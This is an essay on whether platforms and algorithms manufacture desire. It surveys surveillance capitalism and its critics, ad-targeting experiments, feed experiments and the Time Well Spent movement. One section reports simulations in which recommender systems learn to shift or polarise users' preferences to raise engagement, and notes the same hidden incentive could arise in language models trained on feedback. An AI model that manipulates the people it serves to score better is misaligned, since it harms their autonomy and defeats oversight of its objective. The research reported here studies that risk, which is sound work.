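The scheme was also public. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, described it in *Going places with Pokemon Go* (2016). According to Game Developer, Niantic's founder, John Hanke, publicly called sponsored locations a better business model for games than selling things to players. Most players probably never read any of this, but those who walked into a McDonald's to win a battle could see which business they were visiting.

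### How well does targeted advertising work?

Advertising is a better test of Zuboff's theory than a game, because surveillance companies make most of their money from it. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis published the best-known test in 2015, using the ads that eBay bought on search engines. eBay first stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, and 99.5% of the visitors those ads had brought in came through the free search results instead. It then stopped its other search ads on Google in a random set of American regions, and sales there barely changed. The ads did bring in some people who were new to eBay or rarely bought anything there, but most of the money went on ads clicked by regular customers who were already likely to buy.

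eBay was already famous, so a shop that nobody has heard of would probably get more for its money. These ads also responded to what people had just typed and did not rely on knowledge of their character. In 2017 the psychologist Sandra Matz and her colleagues tested something closer to what Zuboff fears. They used Facebook likes to aim ads at extraverts or introverts, or at people more or less open to new experiences. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* notes that these field experiments involved over 3.5 million people, and that Matz's team did not claim that every individual can be targeted successfully.

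In one experiment, a beauty retailer showed women ads written for either extraverts or introverts. Ads that matched the audience led to about 50% more purchases than ads that did not. But only 390 of the roughly 3.1 million people the campaign reached bought anything. If the matched and mismatched groups were about the same size, matching produced about one extra purchase for every 20,000 people shown a matching ad. A retailer might be delighted with that gain, but matching changed very few people's purchases.

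Even this effect may not be due to personality. Dean Eckles and two colleagues replied that Facebook's software shows each ad to the people in the chosen audience who are most likely to respond to it, so two ads can reach different kinds of people. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that a comparison between ads is sound only if the mix of people who see each one is similar. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz's team agreed that differences in audience could undermine such studies in general but argued that they were unlikely to explain their own results. The dispute shows how easily prediction can be mistaken for persuasion, since software that is good at finding buyers can make even an ineffective ad look persuasive.

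Newer experiments at Meta deal with the problem by withholding ads from people at random. Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman and two coauthors estimated, for each of tens of thousands of advertisers, the cost of gaining one customer who would not otherwise have bought. The median was about $44 when Meta could use data on people's activity on other companies' websites and apps, and about $60 when it could not. This is good evidence for part of Zuboff's account, because surveillance made the ads better at changing behavior. It is also evidence against guaranteed outcomes, because showing an ad once costs roughly a cent, which means an advertiser has to pay for thousands of showings to gain one customer.

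More recent work suggests that matching messages to personality affects at least what people say. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people read an iPhone ad that an AI system had written to appeal to extraverts. They said they would pay $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion, but they did not have to pay it. Chatbots can also answer objections, so their persuasive power is a separate question.

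### What the critics say about Zuboff

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, argues in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019) that Zuboff treats surveillance capitalism as a new system with its own laws, when he thinks ordinary capitalist competition for profit would lead companies to do much the same things. He notes that her first book, a nearly 500-page study of computers in the workplace, used the word "capitalism" once, in a quotation. As late as 2009 she was praising Amazon, eBay and Apple for giving people what they wanted.

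Netflix supports Morozov's side, since it tries to raise engagement even though it depends mainly on subscriptions. Turning off autoplay had a far bigger effect than anything in Facebook's experiments. The autoplay study was small, but it suggests that companies have more power over how long people stay than over what they buy or whether they vote. Much of that power comes from controlling the interface, which requires no knowledge of the user.

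The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow replied to Zuboff in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He argues that she believes the companies' sales pitch. Advertisers will pay more for ads that change minds, so companies that sell ads have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Zuboff does often rely on what insiders say about their own work. She quotes a drugstore chain's data scientist who said that making even five percent of people do something they otherwise wouldn't have done involves some loss of self-control on their part. That effect would be very large by the standards of the experiments above, and she offers no measurement to support it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes how the chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, similarly promoted the firm's "ostensible success" at swaying voters by exploiting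 their psychological vulnerabilities.

Doctorow accepts that targeting works, but mainly as a way to find people, such as the few who are shopping for a refrigerator this week. He thinks the companies' power really comes from monopoly. A company that controls what most people see doesn't need to control their minds, and people who dislike it have nowhere else to go. This explains why someone stays on a network where all their friends are better than it explains why someone with several apps to choose from scrolls through all of them until one in the morning.

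Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts but condemns what they describe. When a critic accepts a company's claim that it can control behavior, even in horror, the company gets free advertising. In a 2021 review of Zuboff's book, Hafermalz similarly worries that such a deterministic view may support the hype about all-powerful algorithms. This is a fair complaint about Zuboff's talk of certainty and guaranteed outcomes, but the experiments at Meta and on voting found that the companies do have some influence.

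### Is the attempt itself wrong?

The best defense of Zuboff is that surveillance can wrong people however little it changes their behavior. If a man secretly reads his neighbor's mail to find out when she feels lonely and sells that information to door-to-door salesmen, he has wronged her even if she never buys anything.

In 2017, The Australian reported on a confidential Facebook document written for advertisers. It claimed that the company could tell when young people felt "stressed", "useless" or in need of a confidence boost, and it covered 6.4 million students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. Facebook denied that it let advertisers target people by their emotions. If it did offer this, the offer was objectionable even if the ads didn't change what anyone bought. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* similarly describes trying to persuade people by fitting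 political messages to their personalities without their awareness as arguably manipulative.

The defense fits the contagion experiment best. Kramer and his coauthors counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After an outcry, Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. The defense fits the voting banner less well, because everyone could see the message, and it fits Pokémon Go least.

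Zuboff also believes that the companies need secrecy, because people who notice an attempt to steer them will resist it. At least one study suggests otherwise. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that ads matched to people's personalities remained more persuasive than unmatched ads even when people knew they were being targeted. People may still have a right to know, but disclosure might not protect them much. The finding also casts doubt on Eyal's hope that consumers can defend themselves by learning how products work.

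This defense changes the charge, because secretly studying people in order to influence them may be disrespectful or deceptive, but it manufactures no desire in any of the four senses unless it works. Outsiders also have a harder time judging how well it works than they did in 2014. According to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, no major platform is known to have admitted to a manipulation like the contagion experiment since that study was criticized. The published experiments, which used a week of altered posts or a single banner, were also too short to reveal the slow change in what people want that a ranking system might produce over months or years.

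## Can a recommendation algorithm change what its users want?

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that recommendation algorithms can slowly change what their users want. Social media companies typically design these algorithms to get clicks. One way to get more clicks is to learn what each user likes. Another, Russell argues, is to make users more predictable, because it is easier to find things that a predictable person will click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm might get more clicks by making its users more extreme, even if nobody at the company wants that.

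Changing what users want would be altering their preferences, the hardest of the four senses to prove. Simulations support Russell's account of why a system would benefit from changing its users well, but there is much weaker evidence that this has happened to real people.

### Why it matters how far ahead the system looks

Changing a user can raise a recommendation algorithm's score only if the score depends on what that user does later. In an invented example, an app shows a woman 100 stories a week for two weeks. At first, she clicks on 50% of stories about her town council and 40% of stories about violent crime. But a week of crime stories leaves her worried, and she then clicks on 80% of them.

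| First week | Second week | Clicks in first week | Clicks in second week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Council | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Council | Crime | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Crime | Council | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Crime | Crime | 40 | 80 | 120 |

A system that optimizes only the next click shows her council news in both weeks. A system that optimizes the total shows her crime from the start, giving up 10 clicks in the first week to gain 30 in the second. Engineers set this trade-off with a number called the discount factor, γ, which is how much a later click counts compared with one now:

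value = clicks in first week + γ × clicks in second week

Starting with crime is better when 40 + 80γ is more than 50 + 50γ, that is, when γ is above one third. Engineers call a system with a γ of zero myopic, and such a system gains nothing by changing what she wants.

The sums would be the same if the app had shown her string quartets and she had come to love them, which Hayek would have called an education. We therefore cannot tell from the sums whether the change is bad for her, only that the system would choose either crime or quartets to gain the 20 extra clicks.

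Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies have traditionally used systems that optimize for short-term engagement, but increasingly optimize for long-term engagement. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. YouTube and Meta have led some of the best-known work on this approach.

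### What the simulations found

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a company may not get a myopic system even if it wants one. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm itself causes. A news site's software could cause one by changing what readers are interested in, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Either would improve the site's predictions, but only the first changes anyone's preferences. Krueger and colleagues note that the problem can arise in any system trained on human feedback, which would include language models.

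Their simplest test is a game that a program plays against its own past. In each round it can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now, while cooperating earns a full point more in the next round. A program that considers only its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always learned to. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many of these programs cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. The copying favored programs that happened to cooperate, because their earlier cooperation raised their later scores.

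A/B tests could have the same effect. If a company compares two myopic algorithms for 60 days and keeps the one that led people to watch more, it may be selecting for changes in users that take weeks to appear.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article always made readers more interested in its topic. Adding the copying step made the software better at predicting clicks, and readers' interests drifted faster and further.

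Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a political feed. For each of 30 recommendations per user, their program chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed, based on research about polarization, that seeing articles from the other side makes partisans like their own side's articles more, an effect the program had to learn from clicks.

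The algorithm first showed left-wing users mainly left-wing and centrist articles, to find out what kind of users they were. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Seeing the other side's articles did not have this effect on centrists, so the algorithm mostly showed them what they already liked.

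Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not affect users' later preferences. This definition is helpful because it explains what it means for a system to change users' preferences because the change benefits the system, without referring to the software's intentions. The benefit was small in their simulation. A crude strategy of recommending at random for ten rounds and then sticking with the most successful source earned about as many clicks. The program still learned to tamper every time they retrained it.

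Carroll, Russell and their colleagues wanted companies to be able to detect changes in users' preferences before releasing a system. They simulated users who behaved more predictably once they held certain preferences, which gave the system an incentive to shift users toward those preferences. A system that optimized for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a "myopic" system that optimized only for immediate engagement. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original preferences, the long-term system fell to −0.08 and the myopic one to 1.99. Users of the long-term system were highly engaged with things they would not have valued at the start. The myopic system also shifted users' preferences, though less, so software can change what people want even without an incentive to do so.

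The team then trained a long-horizon system with a penalty for moving users away from their starting preferences, or from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Its score by users' starting preferences rose to 6.21, but its engagement score fell by about 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe engagement as only slightly lower, though a drop of that size might matter to a company that sells ads.

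These simulations show that if there is a way to gain by changing users, standard learning methods can find it without being programmed to look for it. They can't show that such a way exists with real users, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. The researchers even made opposite assumptions. In one simulation an article makes people want more like it, while in another it can make them want more from the other side. Real software would also have more trouble learning to change users, because it would have to connect a click in March with some of the thousands of posts the same person saw in January, while the news and friends were also changing that person's interests.

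### What happens to real users

Field experiments have mostly measured political attitudes, because critics worried most about polarization. Changing a feed clearly changes what people see. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some consenting Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms than people who kept the usual algorithm, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources.

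*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run in the same months with 23,377 Facebook users. In the control group, 54% of what users saw came from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. The researchers cut this share to 36% for the other group.

Neither experiment detected a change in what people believed. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues found none on eight measures and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about enough to move a person from the 50th to the 55th percentile. A third experiment from that election, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% and had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

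YouTube has a reputation for radicalizing people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this with 8,883 people. The researchers built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, viewers chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some viewers got two from each side of the issue, and others got three from the same side as the video they had just watched. The slanted recommendations had little or no effect on most people's opinions. The clearest exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned some people a series of increasingly extreme videos, which didn't shift opinions substantially either.

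Viewing sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for a persuasion experiment, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects that build up over months or years.

The best evidence that a feed can change minds comes from X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party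 did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no such effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts, and 12% of those who switched to it followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who follows an account keeps seeing its posts after switching the algorithm off. This might also explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram, where the researchers altered the feeds of people already used to the algorithm.

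This explanation is plausible, but most of the people who had been using the chronological feed had chosen it themselves, and they may react differently from those who never changed the default. There were only about 1,200 of them, so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. An effect of 0.12 is at the limit of what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the platforms may differ less than the headlines suggest. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, points out that ranking may also change what people post, an indirect effect that all of these experiments could miss.

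Someone can change their mind about Ukraine without wanting anything different from their feed. The experiments provide less evidence about wants, and that evidence mostly suggests stability. In the study by Liu and colleagues, conservatives shown the slanted menu chose conservative videos 12 percentage points more often, but random clicking would have produced about the same increase because the menu had more of those videos. Liberals shifted by only 6 points. On Facebook, people who saw fewer like-minded posts were more likely to like, share or otherwise engage with the ones they did see. Three months of seeing fewer of these posts apparently didn't reduce people's interest in them, although the posts that still reached them may have been the most appealing ones.

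The new follows on X come closest to a changed preference, because people chose those accounts and would keep seeing them in a chronological feed. But the accounts may have suited tastes those people already had. Nothing suggests that X's algorithm promoted conservative accounts because converted users would click more later. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so a system designed only to get the next click might well have picked the same posts.

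A large platform could test Russell's claim directly. It could give one random group of users a long-horizon system and another a myopic one for a year, then offer both groups the same varied selection and see whether their choices differ. Netflix's 60-day experiment was a similar but shorter comparison.

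## What did the "time well spent" movement ask for, and what came of it?

In 2013 Tristan Harris, who had studied in Fogg's laboratory at Stanford and was working at Google, showed his colleagues a slide deck called "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention". The website digitalwellbeing.org later published it as *Google’s Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. Harris said that software exploits our weaknesses so that we "act against our better judgment", which is manufactured desire in the sense of impulse opposed to judgment. This was a more modest charge than Russell's, that software changes what people want.

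Harris listed five weaknesses, including the pull of variable rewards and the fear of missing out. The most original was bad forecasting. When Facebook notifies a woman that a friend has tagged her in a photo, she seems to be choosing whether to see the photo. Harris thought she was really choosing whether to interrupt what she was doing and spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook. He wanted designers to help people foresee such interruptions, to collect notifications into digests, and to put small obstacles in the way of impulses. Google already did the last of these with food, keeping unhealthy snacks in jars and slightly out of sight.

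A company that did all this alone would lose users to its rivals, so Harris thought change had to come from the few companies that set standards for everyone. Google influenced the notifications on more than half the world's mobile phones. He wrote that it also had "fortunate incentives", because its main business was answering people's searches and letting them get on with their lives. That description was generous, since Google also owned YouTube, which he blamed in another slide for keeping people up until three in the morning.

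Harris left Google in 2016 and took the argument to the public in an essay, *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind* (2016). Its main addition is that a menu of choices can replace the question a person started with. In his example, friends looking for somewhere to keep talking after dinner open Yelp, a review site, and are soon comparing photos of cocktails. They don't notice the band playing in the park across the street. Harris also describes businesses that tie what people came for to what the business wants. Grocers put the milk at the back of the store, and Facebook made people go through the news feed to look up an event that night. Harris wanted a direct route to the event.

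He credits these ideas about menus to the designer Joe Edelman, who had worked on a different measure of success at CouchSurfing, a site where travelers find hosts to stay with for free. The site estimated how many good hours hosts and guests had spent together, and then subtracted the time they had spent on the website:

net benefit = good hours together − hours on the site

This measure counts an hour of browsing against the product, while an engagement metric would count it as a success. It suits a product whose benefits come after people close it. It is harder to apply to YouTube, where watching both takes up people's time and provides the benefit, so someone has to judge whether the hour was well spent.

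### Three kinds of distraction

James Williams, who won Google's highest internal award for his work on advertising tools, founded Time Well Spent with Harris in 2014, according to Nautilus' *Modern Media Is a DoS Attack on Your Free Will* (2017). His book *Stand out of our Light* (2018) gave the movement its most developed theory. It distinguishes three kinds of attention, which he calls lights, and each can fail in its own way.

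The *spotlight* is attention to the task at hand. It fails when someone sits down to work and is watching dog videos 45 minutes later. The *starlight* is the ability to steer by larger goals and values. Williams noticed his own starlight failing when he began thinking up clever posts that he did not feel were worth writing, because he had come to value likes for their own sake. The *daylight* is the capacity to reflect and reason, which people need to decide on their goals. Williams, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, says it lets people "want what we want to want".

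People who lose the spotlight act on impulse against their own judgment. Williams's craving for likes is closer to an altered preference, since what he valued had changed. Damage to the daylight, the ability to reflect, would be the most difficult for the movement, because it proposed to judge products by what people think of them on reflection, and people who had lost some of that ability could not judge reliably.

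The evidence is weaker for the deeper harms. Williams says the three lights are a way of exploring the problem, not a scientific claim. For the starlight, he relies mostly on his own experience and on broad trends, such as a study that found fame had become the main value in children's television. In Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017), Harris similarly blames follower counts for making people want fame. But a study of television shows measures what writers put into them, and a trend that affects a whole society leaves no comparison group that could show whether apps caused it. For the daylight, Williams told Nautilus that repeated distractions lower people's effective IQ, but doing worse on a test amid interruptions doesn't show that people lose the ability to choose their goals.

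Williams (2018), in *Freedom of Attention*, the last part of the book, answers that such evidence will never be good enough because technology changes too fast and users differ too much. He writes that demanding randomized trials before acting is like asking for proof that an approaching army has bullets in its guns. This is unconvincing, because technology companies run randomized trials all the time, and Netflix's covered more than eight million people. Williams makes better use of this point when he discusses Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. While others were outraged that Facebook had manipulated people, he regretted that so few concluded that a company able to measure how a design affects people's feelings could use those measurements for their benefit.

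### The Moment survey

Time Well Spent ran its own test with Moment, an iPhone app that records how long people use other apps. After people had seen how long they spent in an app, the movement asked them, "are you happy with your time spent?" (Jezard, 2018, *The mobile apps we use the most may be making us unhappy*).

People who were unhappy with an app usually spent much longer on it. On Facebook, the happy users averaged 18 minutes a day and the unhappy ones 47, according to the Internet Health Report. Thrive Global's *When does Facebook start to make you unhappy* gives 26 and 54 minutes for Instagram, and 33 and 74 for YouTube.

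The survey compares different people, so it doesn't show that Facebook is good for people for 18 minutes and then turns bad. Those who spend 47 minutes on Facebook may have been unhappier, lonelier or more bored to begin with. They had also just seen their total, and the question was about time, so someone who thinks 47 minutes is too much will say so even if they enjoyed most of them. The sample was also unusual. Everyone in it had installed an app to monitor their phone use, and Baer reports in *The apps that make us happiest* that only about 20,000 of half a million users, or 4%, supplied ratings.

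Moment also counted an app as "time well spent" if its happy users spent more time in it than its unhappy ones. Quartz's *Your apps are making you miserable* found that no app with at least 1,000 ratings passed this test on the combined data from the start of 2017 to the beginning of August. Spotify failed although only 4% of its users were unhappy with their time, and so did Facebook, where 61% were. The test isn't much use, because it gives both apps the same result. The share of unhappy users is more informative, and so is an exception that Baer mentions. People used Skype for almost an hour a day and FaceTime for about 40 minutes, and rated both highly. Users can evidently spend a long time in an app and be satisfied when they spend it talking with someone.

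The survey is therefore modest evidence that people use apps on impulse, against their own judgment. It shows that many people who track their phone use regret some of it, and that they regret using some apps far more than others. Measuring how much people's use differs from what they want requires a better method, usually an experiment.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Mark Zuckerberg adopted the movement's phrase in January 2018, promising that time on Facebook would be "time well spent". He announced that Facebook's product teams would aim to help people have more "meaningful social interactions", above all with friends and family, instead of helping them find relevant content. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Facebook soon reported that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut use by about 50 million hours a day. That is about two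 minutes for each of the 1.4 billion people who then used Facebook daily.

Software cannot measure whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook's engineers had to choose things it could count. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal described their scoring system, using documents that former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a photo of a new baby with 40 likes and one substantial comment would score 70 points, while a post about immigration with five likes and ten substantial, furious comments would score 305.

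Facebook's own researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts. European political parties complained to the company that they now had to attack their opponents to be seen. One Polish party estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. That is the party's own account, and politicians have other reasons to go negative. A later adjustment gives better evidence. In September 2020, Facebook reduced the weight of the angry emoji to zero, and its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation and disturbing content but were just as active as before, according to The Washington Post.

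Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. This is true, and experiments around the 2020 election give its defense some support, since changing people's feeds had little effect on their attitudes. But a feed can become more unpleasant without changing anyone's politics. Facebook had promised time that people would value, but it rewarded comments, which are another form of engagement.

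### Screen-time tools

Apple and Google announced tools for monitoring and limiting phone use in mid-2018, and Facebook and Instagram followed in August. The tools typically show people how long they have spent in each app and let them set a daily limit. When the limit on an iPhone runs out, a warning covers the app, but an adult can usually dismiss it with a tap or two.

*Screen Time Tracking/Management* (2019), a post on the investor's blog AVC, reported a small survey in which 24% of 1,000 American adults said they used an app to track their screen time. But tracking alone seems to do little. Laura Zimmermann, who studies consumer behavior, reported in 2021 that people were happy to monitor their phone use but unlikely to reduce it.

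Stricter limits work better. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American Android users and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits. Any change to a limit took effect only the next day. Over 12 weeks, those with the app spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, YouTube and web browsers, a drop of about 16%. The delay probably matters, because it means people can't loosen a limit at the moment they reach it.

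Companies that earn money from attention have little reason to offer stricter time limits. TikTok set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. According to documents from a Kentucky lawsuit that NPR reported on in 2024, TikTok's tests found that the tool reduced daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107. One of the company's measures of success was whether press coverage improved public trust in TikTok.

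### From design to advertising

By August 2018, Harris's ideas had spread widely, but he was unhappy with the result. Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* compared the result to a Pepsi commercial that had used a street protest to sell soda. Companies were getting credit for cosmetic changes while their business stayed the same. Harris by then led the Center for Humane Technology, the nonprofit that had grown out of Time Well Spent. He argued that the cause of addictive design was advertising, which rewards companies for taking as much of people's time as they can.

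He had already told PBS NewsHour in January 2017 that there would be a problem for as long as technology companies depended on advertising. At Stanford that year, he said he had learned this from his own startup. He had wanted to help people learn things, but his customer was The Economist, which paid him to keep readers on its website for longer. He said founders should look at who is paying whom. In 2018, companies publicly agreed with him but went on much as before, which made it harder to believe that they only needed a better idea of good design. TechTarget's *Confronting big tech's role in digital addiction and digital wellness* reports that he later told an audience that companies had little financial incentive to change.

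Advertising cannot be the whole cause, because Netflix, which is funded by subscriptions, pursues engagement too. Harris liked to quote its chief executive's remark that Netflix competes with sleep. Harris's 2013 explanation fits this case better, since it holds that any company competing for people's evenings risks losing them to a rival if it is the first to ease its efforts to keep their attention. Advertising strengthens the incentive because each extra minute can bring in a little more revenue, whereas Netflix gains from an extra episode only if it helps to keep the subscriber.

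Harris also broadened his diagnosis in *How to reverse human downgrading* (2019), which treats shortened attention spans, isolation, teenage depression, polarization and the spread of conspiracy theories as one system of harms that technology platforms cause. The evidence for these harms varies widely. Experiments give much stronger support to the claim that design lengthens use than to the claim that feeds polarize people, and combining the two makes the better-supported claim easier to dismiss.

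### Self-help and the question of whose values

Docherty and Biega (2022) argue in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* that technology companies and their critics both end up telling individuals to take back control of their own use. They consider this a more fundamental weakness in the movement than co-option by companies. This advice suits the companies, which avoid responsibility for their users' well-being while the profitable kinds of use continue.

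This describes screen-time tools accurately, and it fits some of Harris's advice too. He told PBS NewsHour that his home screen held only apps he would never use for longer than he meant to, such as Google Maps. But his essay also proposed a digital "bill of rights" and an independent body that would do for technology what the Food and Drug Administration does for food. Griffith (2016), in *Why Does the Consumer Internet Prey on Our Time*, compared his project to the "organic" label. Williams rejects self-help outright. He told Nautilus that asking people to use more willpower accepts that technology may work against them, and that willpower is "the very thing being undermined". He also avoids the language of addiction and detox, partly because, as Deller (2018) explains in *Nine Dots Prize winner James Williams on Stand Out of Our Light*, it sets the standard for change too high, since a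 product can deserve reform without being addictive.

Docherty and Biega also argue that any measure of well-being assumes some view of how people should live. The usual surveys, which ask individuals how satisfied or happy they feel, reflect a Western and rather individualist view. Other traditions give more weight to duty and social harmony. Companies in California export the assumptions behind such a measure when they build it into products for the whole world.

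Defenders of the movement can reply that it asks users to apply their own standards rather than ranking activities for them. By that measure, an evening of Candy Crush is well spent if the user looks back on it happily. This answers part of the objection, but the movement still treats personal satisfaction as what matters. A woman who spends an hour every night on video calls with a demanding father-in-law might say she is unhappy with the time but would be ashamed to spend less. Facebook's ranking is more open to the objection, because the company decided for everyone that a comment was worth 30 likes.

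Docherty and Biega want designers to state the values behind their measures and to consult the people affected. They do not suggest going back to judging products by engagement, and none of this is a reason to do so. They also compared a standard questionnaire on internet addiction with the data that platforms collect, and expected only two of its eight criteria to show up in that data. For example, the record can look the same whether a man stays online to avoid his family or to talk to them.

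## How far does what people do online differ from what they want on reflection?

Records of what people do online can mislead even a company that wants the best for them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a company that cares only about making its users happy but can observe only what they do. The company therefore assumes that people who use a product more are getting more out of it.

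They compare the company to the host of a party where a guest has absent-mindedly finished a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably welcome a refill, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

### A company that wants its users to be happy

In the model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Impulse acts first: if an item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the user stops to consider whether to leave. Four numbers describe what happens:

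- *v* is the average value of an item to the user, judged on reflection, while the user is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the user's reflective interest continues.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to impulse.

At the start of a session the user is interested and gains *v* − *W* from each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. If *q* is 0.8, for example, there is a one in five chance after each item that the user has had enough, so interest lasts for an average of five items. From then on the user would rather leave, but keeps going for as long as the items appeal to impulse. That adds an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which brings the user nothing and costs *W*. The whole session therefore comes to

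expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the user stays away.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. If nothing appeals to impulse, the average session is five items long and has a net benefit of 5. The company then changes its feed, and sessions get longer. The new items may hold people's reflective interest for longer, which means a higher *q*, or they may be more compulsive, which means a higher *p*.

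| Average session | Net benefit if *q* rose | Net benefit if *p* rose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 5 (*q* = 0.8) | 5 (*p* = 0) |
| 6 items | 6 (*q* = 5/6) | 4 (*p* = 0.5) |
| 8 items | 8 (*q* = 7/8) | 2 (*p* = 0.75) |
| 10 items | 10 (*q* = 0.9) | 0 (*p* = 5/6) |

The company sees only the first column. When sessions reach ten items, its users may be getting twice as much from the product as before, or nothing. The company can't learn which from an A/B test that measures session length, however many people take part.

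If *p* rises any further, the user quits. The company would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, with no warning in session lengths. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. It also means a company can learn something from whether people come back, since that depends on what they expect to gain from a visit.

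More compulsive content isn't always worse for the user. If videos became funnier as well as harder to resist, so that *p* rose from 0 to 0.5 and the value of each item rose from 2 to 2.4, the net benefit would rise from 5 to 6. If the company then raised *p* to 0.75 and the value to 2.6, sessions would grow to eight items but the net benefit would fall back to 5.

Engagement can also be a poor measure of benefit when people aren't acting on impulse. Suppose a cooking course has five videos worth 3 each to the viewer, and watching each one takes time worth 1. The net benefit is 10. If the company stretches the same course to ten videos worth 1.5 each, people who want to learn the recipe will watch all ten, and the net benefit falls to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide when little of the content is compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable.

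The model assumes that each item is an independent draw from the same pool and that the feed does not adapt during a session, though many real feeds do. It also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them on average. If they were too optimistic, they would keep coming back to a product that made them worse off. In the model, past use does not change what people want later, so it covers conflicts between impulse and judgment but not preferences altered by use. It treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, which philosophers may dispute.

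The model shows that how much people use a platform can differ from how much they benefit from it, but it doesn't measure the difference on any actual platform. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answers with the time they actually spend. Economists have made a similar comparison using people's choices as well as their opinions.

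### How much use comes from a lack of self-control?

The experiment that gave American Android users an app for setting daily limits was part of a larger study. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to separate two causes of heavy use. One is a self-control problem, which means that people use an app more today than they would have chosen in advance. The other is habit, which means that using the app more today makes them want to use it more tomorrow.

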